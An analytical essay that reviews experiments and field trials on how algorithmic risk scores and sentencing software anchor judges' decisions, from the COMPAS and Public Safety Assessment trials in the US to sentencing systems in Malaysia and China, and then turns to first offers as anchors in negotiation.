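Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10. Online workers read 40 short profiles of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. In the first experiment, 75 workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for 75 who also saw the COMPAS scores and 53.5% for 75 who saw the scores with a written warning about possible racial bias. The differences were not statistically significant, so there was no evidence that seeing the scores improved accuracy, even though COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

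The second experiment varied the score shown for the same defendants. One group saw each COMPAS score lowered by 3 points and another saw it raised by 3, within limits of 0 and 10. The workers' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the low group and 5.96 in the high group. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 0.57. The group averages suggest a lower index of about 0.35 to 0.42, because they differ by 2.08, while the two altered scores were five or six points apart for any defendant with an original score from 2 to 8. This lower estimate is still as large as the index from the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

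Both results can be true because workers can anchor on a score without becoming more or less accurate overall. A worker who moves toward the score will correct some mistakes and adopt some of the score's errors. The second experiment tests independence better because only the number varied, although these workers, like those in the experiment that Collins discusses, did not know that the researchers had altered it.

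Two other experiments from 2019, both in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, found modest effects. In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiment, participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's help, but still much less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effect among high-risk defendants differed by race. In Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's.

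That 7% may understate the influence, since advice can change a yes-or-no prediction only when the person disagrees with it. If participants already agreed with the algorithm in 65% of cases, for example, they would have switched in a fifth of the 35% where they disagreed.

### Two randomised trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed researchers to test the PSA in real bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the court the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Commissioners, the judicial officers who ran the hearings, decided whether a defendant had to pay cash bail or could leave on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. With or without the printout, they had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and record.

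An early analysis by Imai and colleagues covered the first arrests of 1,891 people. Commissioners granted signature bonds in 705 of the 948 cases with a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and in 705 of the 943 cases without one. Based on those totals, the PSA seems to have had no influence.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations case by case. The decisions matched the recommendations in 75.5% of cases when commissioners had seen them and 69.9% when they had not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial's table gives the 69.9% rate for commissioners without the PSA, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with access to the PSA followed it 70% of the time.

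*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, that is too recent to be in the review. There is no hearing. A judge logs in, reads the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, searches the defendant's record if they wish, and decides. Half the defendants, chosen at random, had a PSA in the file. The Utah judges were much stricter than the tool, whereas in Dane County the tool was usually stricter when it disagreed with the commissioners.

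The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not, so the published counts show how often judges disagreed with each type of recommendation.

| Trial | Recommendation | Judge disagreed without seeing it | Judge disagreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County | Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah | Release without bail | 80% | 72% |
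| Utah | Stricter than release without bail | 15% | 16% |

In Dane County, PSA recommendations of cash bail made commissioners stricter, and recommendations of a signature bond made them more lenient. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the totals barely changed. In Utah, only recommendations to release had a visible effect, and the share of all defendants whom judges released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Judges in both places still rejected many of the PSA's recommendations, including most of the recommendations to release in Utah.

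### Did the decisions get better?

A shift toward the PSA is justified if it reduces mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: granting a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second kind can't be identified in any single case, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it.

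Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in these invisible mistakes. The share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of them either gets a signature bond, in which case the good behaviour is visible, or has to post cash bail unnecessarily:

share who would behave well = share released who behave well + share given unnecessary cash bail

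The left side is equal in the two groups, so any rise in the first term on the right must mean an equal fall in the second.

In the early data, defendants who got a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of mistake together fell by about 1.7 points, but a rough standard error from the same counts is 3.7 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. With updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, though the trial was still too small to exclude a change of a few points in either direction.

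They also estimated that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did. Their best rule for using the tool was to show or follow its recommendation only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set. Showing it only then would have cut mistakes about new crimes by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. This is close to a direct estimate of how much weight the recommendation warranted, which was near zero for most cases in Dane County.

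This result is specific to this tool and this county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. A tool that good would deserve much more weight. But newer software isn't automatically better. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model now far behind the best, it would, like the PSA, have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did.

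*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the Wisconsin trial, which agree with the interim ones. Commissioners moved modestly but significantly toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when commissioners had no printout and 45% when they had one. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime was similar, at 27% without the printout and 28% with it, and the trial found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

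Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have had little effect, since the researchers estimate that the type of bond would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

Imai and colleagues compared Utah judges' decisions with and without the PSA under many assumptions about how harmful a new crime and cash bail are. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the decisions with the PSA look, because judges who saw it required bail less often.

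### Virginia's sentencing scores

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that identifies low-risk people among those convicted of drug, fraud and larceny offences and recommends alternatives to prison for them, such as probation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that high scores led judges to give longer sentences and low scores led them to give shorter ones, though judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Use of the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety and no overall fall in imprisonment.

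In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider this reassuring, because they would expect automation bias to grow as judges got used to the tool. The decline is evidence against growing automation bias, but it doesn't show whether judges gave the scores too much weight at the start or too little at the end.

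Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was white. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. Some of these departures may reflect legitimate aims, since a judge may think that a young offender deserves mercy even if youth raises the risk of another crime. The racial difference is hard to defend in the same way.

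A second Virginia study, by Yi-Jen Ho, examined more than 50,000 convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This result and Stevenson and Doleac's finding on imprisonment can both be right, because Ho's figures are for offenders whom the tool identified as low-risk, while Stevenson and Doleac looked at the overall effect, which also includes longer sentences for people with high scores. Ho found a similar racial pattern, with judges refusing the tool's recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black defendants.

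Ho also found that the reoffending rate was about 14% when the judge accepted a recommended alternative and about 26% when the judge chose jail instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But the judges may have jailed people because they saw signs of danger that the tool missed, and the higher rate would then reflect good judgment. Jail may also have made people more likely to reoffend, and the comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

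### Which judges should override?

Judges differ greatly in how far they follow a risk tool. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges' age, former occupation and district predicted some of the variation, but half of the variation remained unexplained. Judges who overrode the tool often did so because they weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against the defendant than the tool did.

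Most of these overrides seem to have achieved little. The judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but defendants in both groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the second group could release more people without harming public safety if they followed the tool more often.

A minority of the 62 judges studied by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang made better decisions than the algorithm, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. The judges received cases at random. To find out how some did better, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely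 to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

Both groups used private information, but only one had chosen facts that predicted anything. How much weight a judge should give the same score therefore varies from judge to judge, and a court cannot tell from the number of overrides whether a judge is using the tool well. The study is small, and the researchers had to infer from past decisions which facts each group relied on.

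### Why judges move less than laboratory volunteers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The trials support the first conclusion. The evidence for the second is weaker, because frequent overrides don't show that judges give the score the right weight. If the PSA deserved almost no weight in most Dane County cases, even a small shift toward it may have been too much. Judges clearly shifted less toward the scores than Vaccaro and Waldo's online workers did, for several possible reasons.

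The workers saw a score out of 10 and answered on nearly the same scale, so they could start from the number and adjust it. A judge who sees a 5 must first decide what it means for bail. The Maryland errors fit this explanation because they changed a recommendation expressed in months, and tools that propose a sentence also spare the judge that step. But the PSA printout also recommends either release or bail, the same terms the judge uses, and judges often rejected that recommendation, so the difference in scale is probably only part of the explanation.

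Recommendations can also change fewer decisions when judges already agree with them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, commissioners would have disagreed with about 30% of the recommendations without seeing them, and seeing them removed a little under a fifth of that disagreement. In Utah, judges would have disagreed with about 58%, but seeing the recommendations removed only about a tenth of that disagreement. Prior agreement helps explain the small effect in Wisconsin, but not the one in Utah.

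Judges may also resist a score because they have other evidence, whereas the online workers had only a short paragraph. If so, the Utah judges should have followed the tool more closely than the Wisconsin commissioners did, because they heard no lawyers or defendants and so were closer to the workers' position, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the two places differ in many other ways, including how strict the judges were to begin with.

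The law professor Frank Pasquale has suggested, more cynically, that judges may follow an algorithm only when it gives them a convenient excuse for what they already want to do. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a Dane County hearing in which the defendant had three pending cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, according to PBS Wisconsin. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

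That remark could describe a score that settled a difficult case or one that justified a decision the commissioner had already made. If judges used scores only in the second way, however, their decisions would be the same with and without them, and both trials found a difference. A judge who wants to release someone but fears blame for a later crime may also feel safer doing so with an official recommendation on file. That would not be anchoring, because the score would change the decision without changing the judge's opinion of the risk, but the trial data would look the same in either case.

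### Why a null result doesn't rule out anchoring

The PSA could have influenced the commissioners' judgment in Dane County even though it had no effect on crime there. Each group had 705 signature bonds, but equal totals can hide shifts in opposite directions. The early analysis by Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

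A score can also change how risky a defendant seems without changing the decision. Suppose a commissioner requires cash bail whenever the chance of a missed court date seems to be above 40%. High scores raise the commissioner's estimates for two defendants by 10 points each, from 20% to 30% for the first and from 35% to 45% for the second. Only the second defendant has to post bail, so a trial that measures only decisions would miss the change in the first defendant's estimate.

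Effects on crime are even harder to detect. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, the printout led judges to deny a signature bond to about 13 in every 100 who would otherwise have received one. If only 5% of people behave differently depending on bail, the printout would have changed the behavior of fewer than one in 100 of these defendants (0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065), too small a difference for the trial to detect. But all 13 would have had to find money for their release or stay in jail.

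The tool could also have influenced decisions in the cases without a printout, because the same commissioners decided both kinds. A commissioner who has read hundreds of assessments may start to give a missed court date the same weight the tool does, even in cases without one. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. Imai and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and they studied only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design can alter the effect it measures.

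Both trials compared decisions made with a printout to decisions made without one. Vaccaro and Waldo showed online workers different scores for the same defendant, but neither trial did this with judges, so the results don't show how a commissioner would have treated a person with a score of 5 if the printout had shown a 2.

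## What happens when software recommends the sentence itself?

Some courts in Malaysia and China use software that recommends a fine or a number of months in prison instead of scoring the defendant's risk. Judges don't have to translate such a figure into a sentence, so we might expect it to influence them more than American risk scores do. The evidence on this software is weaker than the evidence from the American trials, because it comes mainly from individual judgments, acceptance rates and fieldwork.

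### Malaysia's sentencing system

Malaysian courts first used their system in February 2020, in drug possession and rape cases in Sabah and Sarawak, the country's two states on Borneo. The judiciary developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) describes its extension in July 2021 to lower courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, where it covered 20 common offences, including theft, assault and traffic violations.

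The court enters a few facts about the case. For drug possession, these include the weight of the drugs and the defendant's age and employment record, according to Foong's summary of the first judgment to describe the system (*Bread & Kaya 27*, 2021). Abang Iskandar, the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, gave Liew a longer list that adds marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals (*How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*). The developer removed race to reduce the risk of bias (Reuters, *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, 2022). A judge could hardly announce a longer sentence because the defendant was single or had once been acquitted, but outsiders can't easily check how much weight the system gives such facts. Khong and Ho had to hypothesise what kind of algorithm it uses (*Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, 2022).

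The program learned from sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak passed between 2014 and 2019. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considered five years of data somewhat limited. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) reports that courts on the Malay Peninsula also get recommendations based on those cases.

In the first case, the program recommended 10 months in prison with a probability of 54.31%. Khong and Ho discuss what such a percentage could mean, which matters to a magistrate deciding how far to trust the recommendation. Foong's summary suggests that the program attaches percentages to a fine and to imprisonment and recommends whichever is higher. If so, 54.31% means that the program rated prison only slightly more likely than a fine. If it is instead the probability of a sentence of exactly 10 months, it indicates quite high confidence.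 The system used on the peninsula gives a range, which at least indicates that more than one sentence would be normal.

Abang Iskandar told Liew that the program also saves time. Reading the past judgments that lawyers may submit takes at least an hour, whereas the program takes a few minutes. But a judge who reads ten old cases also learns how widely the sentences varied and which facts explained the differences. Without that information, a judge has less basis for disagreeing with the program's figure.

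Abang Iskandar also pointed out that the recommendation doesn't bind the court, and that a judge may depart from it because of facts the program leaves out. This is a sensible division of labour, but the judge has to know which facts the program has already counted. If the program takes two months off because the defendant has a steady job, a judge who doesn't know this might take off two more for the same reason. A judge might also wrongly assume that the program has allowed for the defendant's illness, and the defendant would then get no discount for it.

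### Four sentences

The first defendant was Denis Modili, whom police had caught with 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that the software "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing" (New Straits Times, *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing*, 2020). He also argued that it breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equality. The magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, left the constitutional question to a higher court and treated the recommendation as a guideline. The program recommended 10 months and she imposed 12, citing deterrence and the high rate of drug cases in the area. On appeal, the High Court cut the sentence to 6 months without giving reasons or addressing the constitutional question.

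On the same day, the magistrate sentenced a second man, Christopher Divingson Mainol, to the 9 months the program recommended for possessing 0.16 grams. Mainol had 16 times as much of the drug as Denis, but the program recommended a month less for him. Denis was already serving a sentence for another drug offence, which may explain the difference, but a lawyer would need the program's formula to check.

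The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes two later cases. In 2021, a Kuala Lumpur magistrate fined Adrian Kheung Peng Yin 1,800 ringgit for voluntarily causing hurt, although the program had proposed 800 to 1,000. In the other case, Sukerdi bin Damit received the 10-month sentence that the program recommended for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. He appealed, partly on the ground that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence in 2025 because the magistrate had applied the right principles and "taken into account all relevant considerations".

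The Sandakan court checked the magistrate's reasoning, as appeal courts normally do. If Strack and Mussweiler are right about how anchoring works, an anchored magistrate's reasons would probably pass the same check.

### Can a departure still be anchored?

Denis's sentence was two months above the recommendation, but that doesn't show whether the magistrate used her own judgment, because nobody recorded the sentence she would have chosen without the program. The table applies the weight-of-advice formula to several sentences she might have chosen.

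| Sentence she would have chosen alone (months) | Weight on the recommended 10 months, given a sentence of 12 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 11 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.86 |

If she would have imposed 12 months anyway, the program had no effect. If she would have imposed 24, it halved the sentence, and her decision to override it hides how strongly it influenced her. If she would have imposed 6, as the High Court later did, the program may have raised her starting point to 10 before she added two months for deterrence. Her stated reasons are consistent with all three possibilities. A high rate of drug crime is a reason to be stricter, but it doesn't explain why she added two months rather than eight.

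Kheung's fine of 1,800 ringgit is open to the same doubt, although it is 80% above the program's maximum of 1,000 ringgit. A magistrate who would otherwise have imposed 3,000 ringgit would have come down 1,200 of the 2,000 ringgit to that maximum, a weight of 0.6.

A high rate of overrides is therefore weak evidence of independence. The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in a third of the pilot cases. In some of the other cases, they reduced the sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some they raised it because they thought the recommendation too weak a deterrent. But a change of one month and a change of three years each count as one override. A third is also quite high if "followed" means that the judge imposed exactly the recommended term, since judges who had never seen a recommendation would often choose a term a month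 or two longer or shorter.

Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, told Reuters that the AI "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its recommendation without question. Courts could test this impression using the method of the Maryland study. Clerks and magistrates presumably make mistakes when they enter a drug weight or an age. If courts kept the entries, researchers could compute the correct recommendation and measure how much the error affected the sentence.

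### Shanghai's "206" system

In Shanghai, judges usually receive the software's recommended sentence through a prosecutor. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe the city's "206" system, which assists prosecutors and judges from the decision to detain a suspect through to sentencing. A prosecutor enters a case's details, and an algorithm trained on past verdicts finds similar cases and recommends a sentence. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

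Most Chinese criminal cases (87%, according to Wu and Lin) now involve a form of plea bargain in which the defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment in return for leniency. The prosecutor recommends a sentence, and since 2018 the law has directed courts to generally adopt it. Prosecutors may also show the defendant the program's prediction during the negotiation, such as three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a guilty plea. The prediction can therefore influence the defendant deciding whether to plead guilty, then the prosecutor making the recommendation, and then the judge passing sentence.

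Malaysian defendants also learn the recommended sentence. Daud reports that the court read Denis the recommendation of 10 months before taking his plea a second time, to make sure the plea was unequivocal. David Wong, then chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said defendants could change their plea after learning the possible sentence. This warning is useful, but a defendant who pleads guilty because 10 months sounds tolerable has no guarantee of getting that sentence.

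Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI assistance also took 23% less time. The higher acceptance rate could suggest that judges defer to the software, but there are several other explanations.

One explanation is that the software predicts judges' decisions well. It learned from their past verdicts, so it should help a prosecutor propose a sentence that the judge already had in mind. For a rough estimate of the improvement needed, suppose that a judge accepts any recommendation within a fixed distance of the sentence they would have chosen alone, and that the gaps between the two follow a bell curve centred on zero. An acceptance rate of 65.6% then puts the limit at 0.95 standard deviations from the centre, and a rate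 of 75.8% puts it at 1.17. If the limit hasn't changed, the standard deviation of the gaps must have fallen by about a fifth (1 − 0.95/1.17). The software would therefore need to make prosecutors' forecasts only about a fifth more accurate to produce the whole increase, even if no judge was anchored.

The two sets of cases may also differ. If prosecutors used the software more often for routine thefts than for unusual crimes, judges would have accepted more of the AI-supported recommendations anyway. Judges can also use 206, and a judge who does may get the same recommendation as the prosecutor. The match would look like a second opinion, although both recommendations would have come from the same program.

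In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors who had seen the recommended figure found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts of the case might have justified doing so. This is more direct evidence of anchoring than the acceptance rates, but it can't measure the size of the effect. Wu and Lin identified another motive for staying close to the figure, since a prosecutor who follows the program can blame it or its developer if the sentence turns out to be wrong. A prosecutor who follows the figure only to avoid blame is not anchored, though the defendant faces the same recommendation.

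Defence lawyers have no access to 206 and often don't know that the prosecution is using it. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment with German law students, the defence's demand affected the sentence at least as much as the prosecution's. A defence lawyer who can't examine the program or run it on different facts will find it harder to propose an equally credible number.

### Exact figures and deviation alerts

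A study of 32,916 Chinese drink-driving judgments, published in February 2026, examined how far prosecutors' recommendations predetermine sentences. It tested whether judges follow recommendations because the 2018 law told them to or because the recommendations are precise. The study found more support for precision, since judges had adopted nearly all recommendations before 2018 as well. After allowing for other differences between cases, the effect on the judge's sentence depended significantly on whether the prosecutor made a general recommendation, gave a range or named an exact term.

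The researchers suggest that an exact recommendation works as an anchor, and that prosecutors and judges have also gradually come to agree on the usual sentence for this offence. These explanations are hard to separate. Prosecutors can most easily name an exact term when everyone knows what the sentence will be, and in such cases the judge would have chosen nearly the same term without a recommendation. Matching cases on their recorded facts reduces this problem but can't remove it if some of what makes a sentence easy to predict is missing from the written judgment.

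The study concerns prosecutors' recommendations, whether or not software helped produce them, but it is relevant to how software should present its results. An exact figure such as Denis's 10 months probably leaves a judge less room than a range does. Software may also make prosecutors more willing to name an exact term where they would once have given a range.

Some Chinese courts go further and monitor departures. Chinese courts have used sentencing software since 2006, when a district court in Shandong introduced a program, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025). Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes newer systems that issue an alert when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some automatically propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership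 before proceeding, so departing takes more work than complying. Other systems draft the whole judgment, and judges at one court in Jiangsu told Luo that theirs offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

An alert that appears after the judge has drafted a sentence can't have anchored the draft. If a judge writes 24 months, receives an alert that similar cases got 36, and finally imposes 34, all three figures are on record. The judge has moved 10 of the 12 months toward the advice, so the weight of advice is about 0.83. Chinese courts may therefore hold the data that Malaysian courts lack. But the weight would reflect fear of the leadership as well as any change of mind, and judges who expect an alert may draft close to the usual sentence to avoid one. A low rate of alerts could then mean either that judges agree with the system or that they are avoiding its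 alerts.

In March 2026, Zhang Jun, the president of China's top court, warned that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### A judge against an AI

Institutional pressure may explain much of the deference in Chinese courts. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested people who were under no such pressure. In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges and help decide the verdict and the sentence. The study recruited 1,735 people for one online experiment and 1,731 for another, and asked them to sentence a killer on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

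Every participant received advice from an experienced judge and from an AI trained on a large body of case law, and the two always disagreed. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped. The motive for the killing also varied. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband in his sleep, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

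Which adviser favoured prison made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy. Mitigating circumstances had a large effect, lowering the average answer from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

The AI may have influenced the participants despite this result. Suppose the judge's advice moves the average answer by j points and the AI's moves it by a points, each toward the outcome it favours. The answer rises by j − a when the judge favours prison and by a − j when the AI does. The two groups differ by 2(j − a), which is zero whenever the judge and the AI are equally influential, whether both have a strong influence or neither has any. Neither experiment included a group that received no advice, or advice from only one source, which would have separated these possibilities.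 The advice was also a choice between two outcomes rather than a number of years, so the experiments concern deference more than anchoring.

About half the participants failed a check that they had read the case properly, which left 787 people in the first analysis and 860 in the second. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which people acting as jurors deferred to sentencing requests from both experts and an AI, but more to the experts when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions. The studies suggest that people don't automatically dismiss an AI's opinion on punishment, but they don't show how much it influences them.

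### The case for following the software

Judges would be right to move a long way toward a recommendation if it were better than their own estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) offers some evidence that it could be. In this Israeli study, 123 retired judges sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude, using several styles of prompt. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

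Consistency is an advantage of such software. When judges disagree as widely as Englich's judges did about identical files, the sentence depends heavily on who is judging. If the judges' average is roughly just, a program that stays near it would spare many defendants an arbitrary sentence.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and use the judges' average as a minimal benchmark. They argue that programs that beat the judges on this benchmark are "closer to any plausible ground truth". This is true of a program that matches the average exactly, but not of every program that comes closer to it than the judges do. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that recommends 7 years differs from it by only 1. But if the just sentence is 4 years, the program is off by 3 years, slightly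 more than the judges' average error of 2.8.

A program that recommended exactly 6 years would be wrong by only 2 years. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from judge to judge, so the average is never further from the just sentence than the judges typically are. But any error the judges share remains in the average, and a program that reproduces the average will repeat that error in every case.

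Two cases are also too few to show that a model responds properly to differences between defendants. A model could recommend a sentence near the average in both and still give too little credit for youth or remorse. The study tested the models alone, so it can help assess how much weight a recommendation might deserve but doesn't show how much judges would give it.

Agreement between the software and judges becomes even harder to interpret once the judges have seen its recommendations. Malaysia's original data ended in 2019, before the program could influence any sentence, but developers may retrain such systems on newer cases. Suppose that judges would impose 12 months for an offence, the program recommends 10, and they weigh its recommendation equally with their own view. The average sentence becomes 11 months, and a retrained program recommends 11. If the judges still think 12 is right,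 the next average is 11.5, and the program's error gradually disappears. But if they judge what is usual from recent cases, they will also come to think 11 is right. The program's recommendations will then match the judges' sentences exactly, even though those sentences are one month shorter than the judges would have imposed without the program.

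## How much does the first figure decide a negotiation?

A negotiator needs the other side's agreement to settle, whereas a judge can depart from a recommended sentence without anyone's consent. The first number in a negotiation also often comes from an opponent who benefits if it works as an anchor.

Suppose a drug company wants to sell a factory. It could otherwise sell the equipment for $17 million, so it will accept no less. The buyer could build a new plant for $25 million, so it will pay no more. Negotiation researchers call these limits *reservation prices*. Any price between them leaves both companies better off than no deal, but the limits alone don't determine where in this $8 million *bargaining range* the price will fall.

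The recipient of an opening offer can use it to guess the other side's limit. A seller who asks for $21 million would presumably accept that amount, so the seller's limit can't be higher. An opening of $36 million reveals much less, because the buyer would never have paid that much anyway. The offer also acts as an anchor by bringing to mind facts that fit it. Oesch and Galinsky's *First offers in negotiations* describes both effects. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of mechanics who saw a low price for a car and concentrated on its worn belts and ailing clutch instead of its low mileage.

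### Opening offers in the laboratory

Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler published the best-known experiments in 2001, in *First offers as anchors*. Pairs of people negotiated a sale, face to face or by email. The side that made the first offer got the better price, and the offer strongly predicted the final price. Oesch and Galinsky report that when negotiators were given no special instructions, first offers explained more than half of the variance in prices (a correlation above 0.7).

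Galinsky and Mussweiler also tested three ways for the recipient to resist the first offer. Some recipients thought about the opponent's alternatives to a deal in the first experiment, the opponent's reservation price in the second, and their own target in the third. Each of these removed the advantage of opening first. This fits Strack and Mussweiler's memory-based account of anchoring, since a buyer who considers what the seller would do without a deal is looking for facts that count against the seller's figure.

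However, the advantage may have shrunk rather than vanished. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, list correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between offer and price for the experiments in which recipients considered the opponent's alternative or limit, but the samples were only 19 and 16. With a sample of 19, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.66.

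### From a correlation to dollars

Orr and Guthrie's article, published in 2006, was the first meta-analysis of anchors in negotiation. It combined 19 results from 16 articles and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the outcome. Orr and Guthrie put this in lay terms as about 50 cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer. That would be right only if opening offers and final prices varied equally. The general formula is

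change in price per extra dollar offered = correlation × (standard deviation of prices / standard deviation of offers)

In repeated simulated sales of the factory, the final price would always fall between $17 million and $25 million, but a seller could open at any figure. Suppose the standard deviation is $4 million for opening offers and $2 million for final prices. With a correlation of 0.497, the slope is 0.497 × 2/4, or about 0.25, so a seller who asks for $1 million more can expect to get about $250,000 more. This estimate assumes that the offer causes the whole difference, but sellers who open high may also be more stubborn later, which would explain some of the extra money.

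Experiments that assign the number at random avoid this problem. In one that Orr and Guthrie describe, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller had another customer willing to pay $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000. They paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 on average, or about 32 cents more for each extra dollar in the tip. But the tip was about the seller's alternative, which a sensible buyer would consider.

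A liability policy's limit, the most that the insurer must pay, is a better test of independence because, like a damages cap, it is unrelated to how badly anyone was hurt. Rachlinski and Guthrie asked insurance professionals for the most they would pay a student with broken ribs, a broken arm and recurring nightmares after a road accident. None would pay the full limit, but the average maximum was $51,111 when the limit was $150,000 and $79,352 when it was $500,000. The anchoring index is about 0.08, or 0.03 using the medians of $50,000 and $60,000. The effect is small per dollar of limit, but the higher limit raised the average maximum by more than half. A second experiment with insurers found no significant effect.

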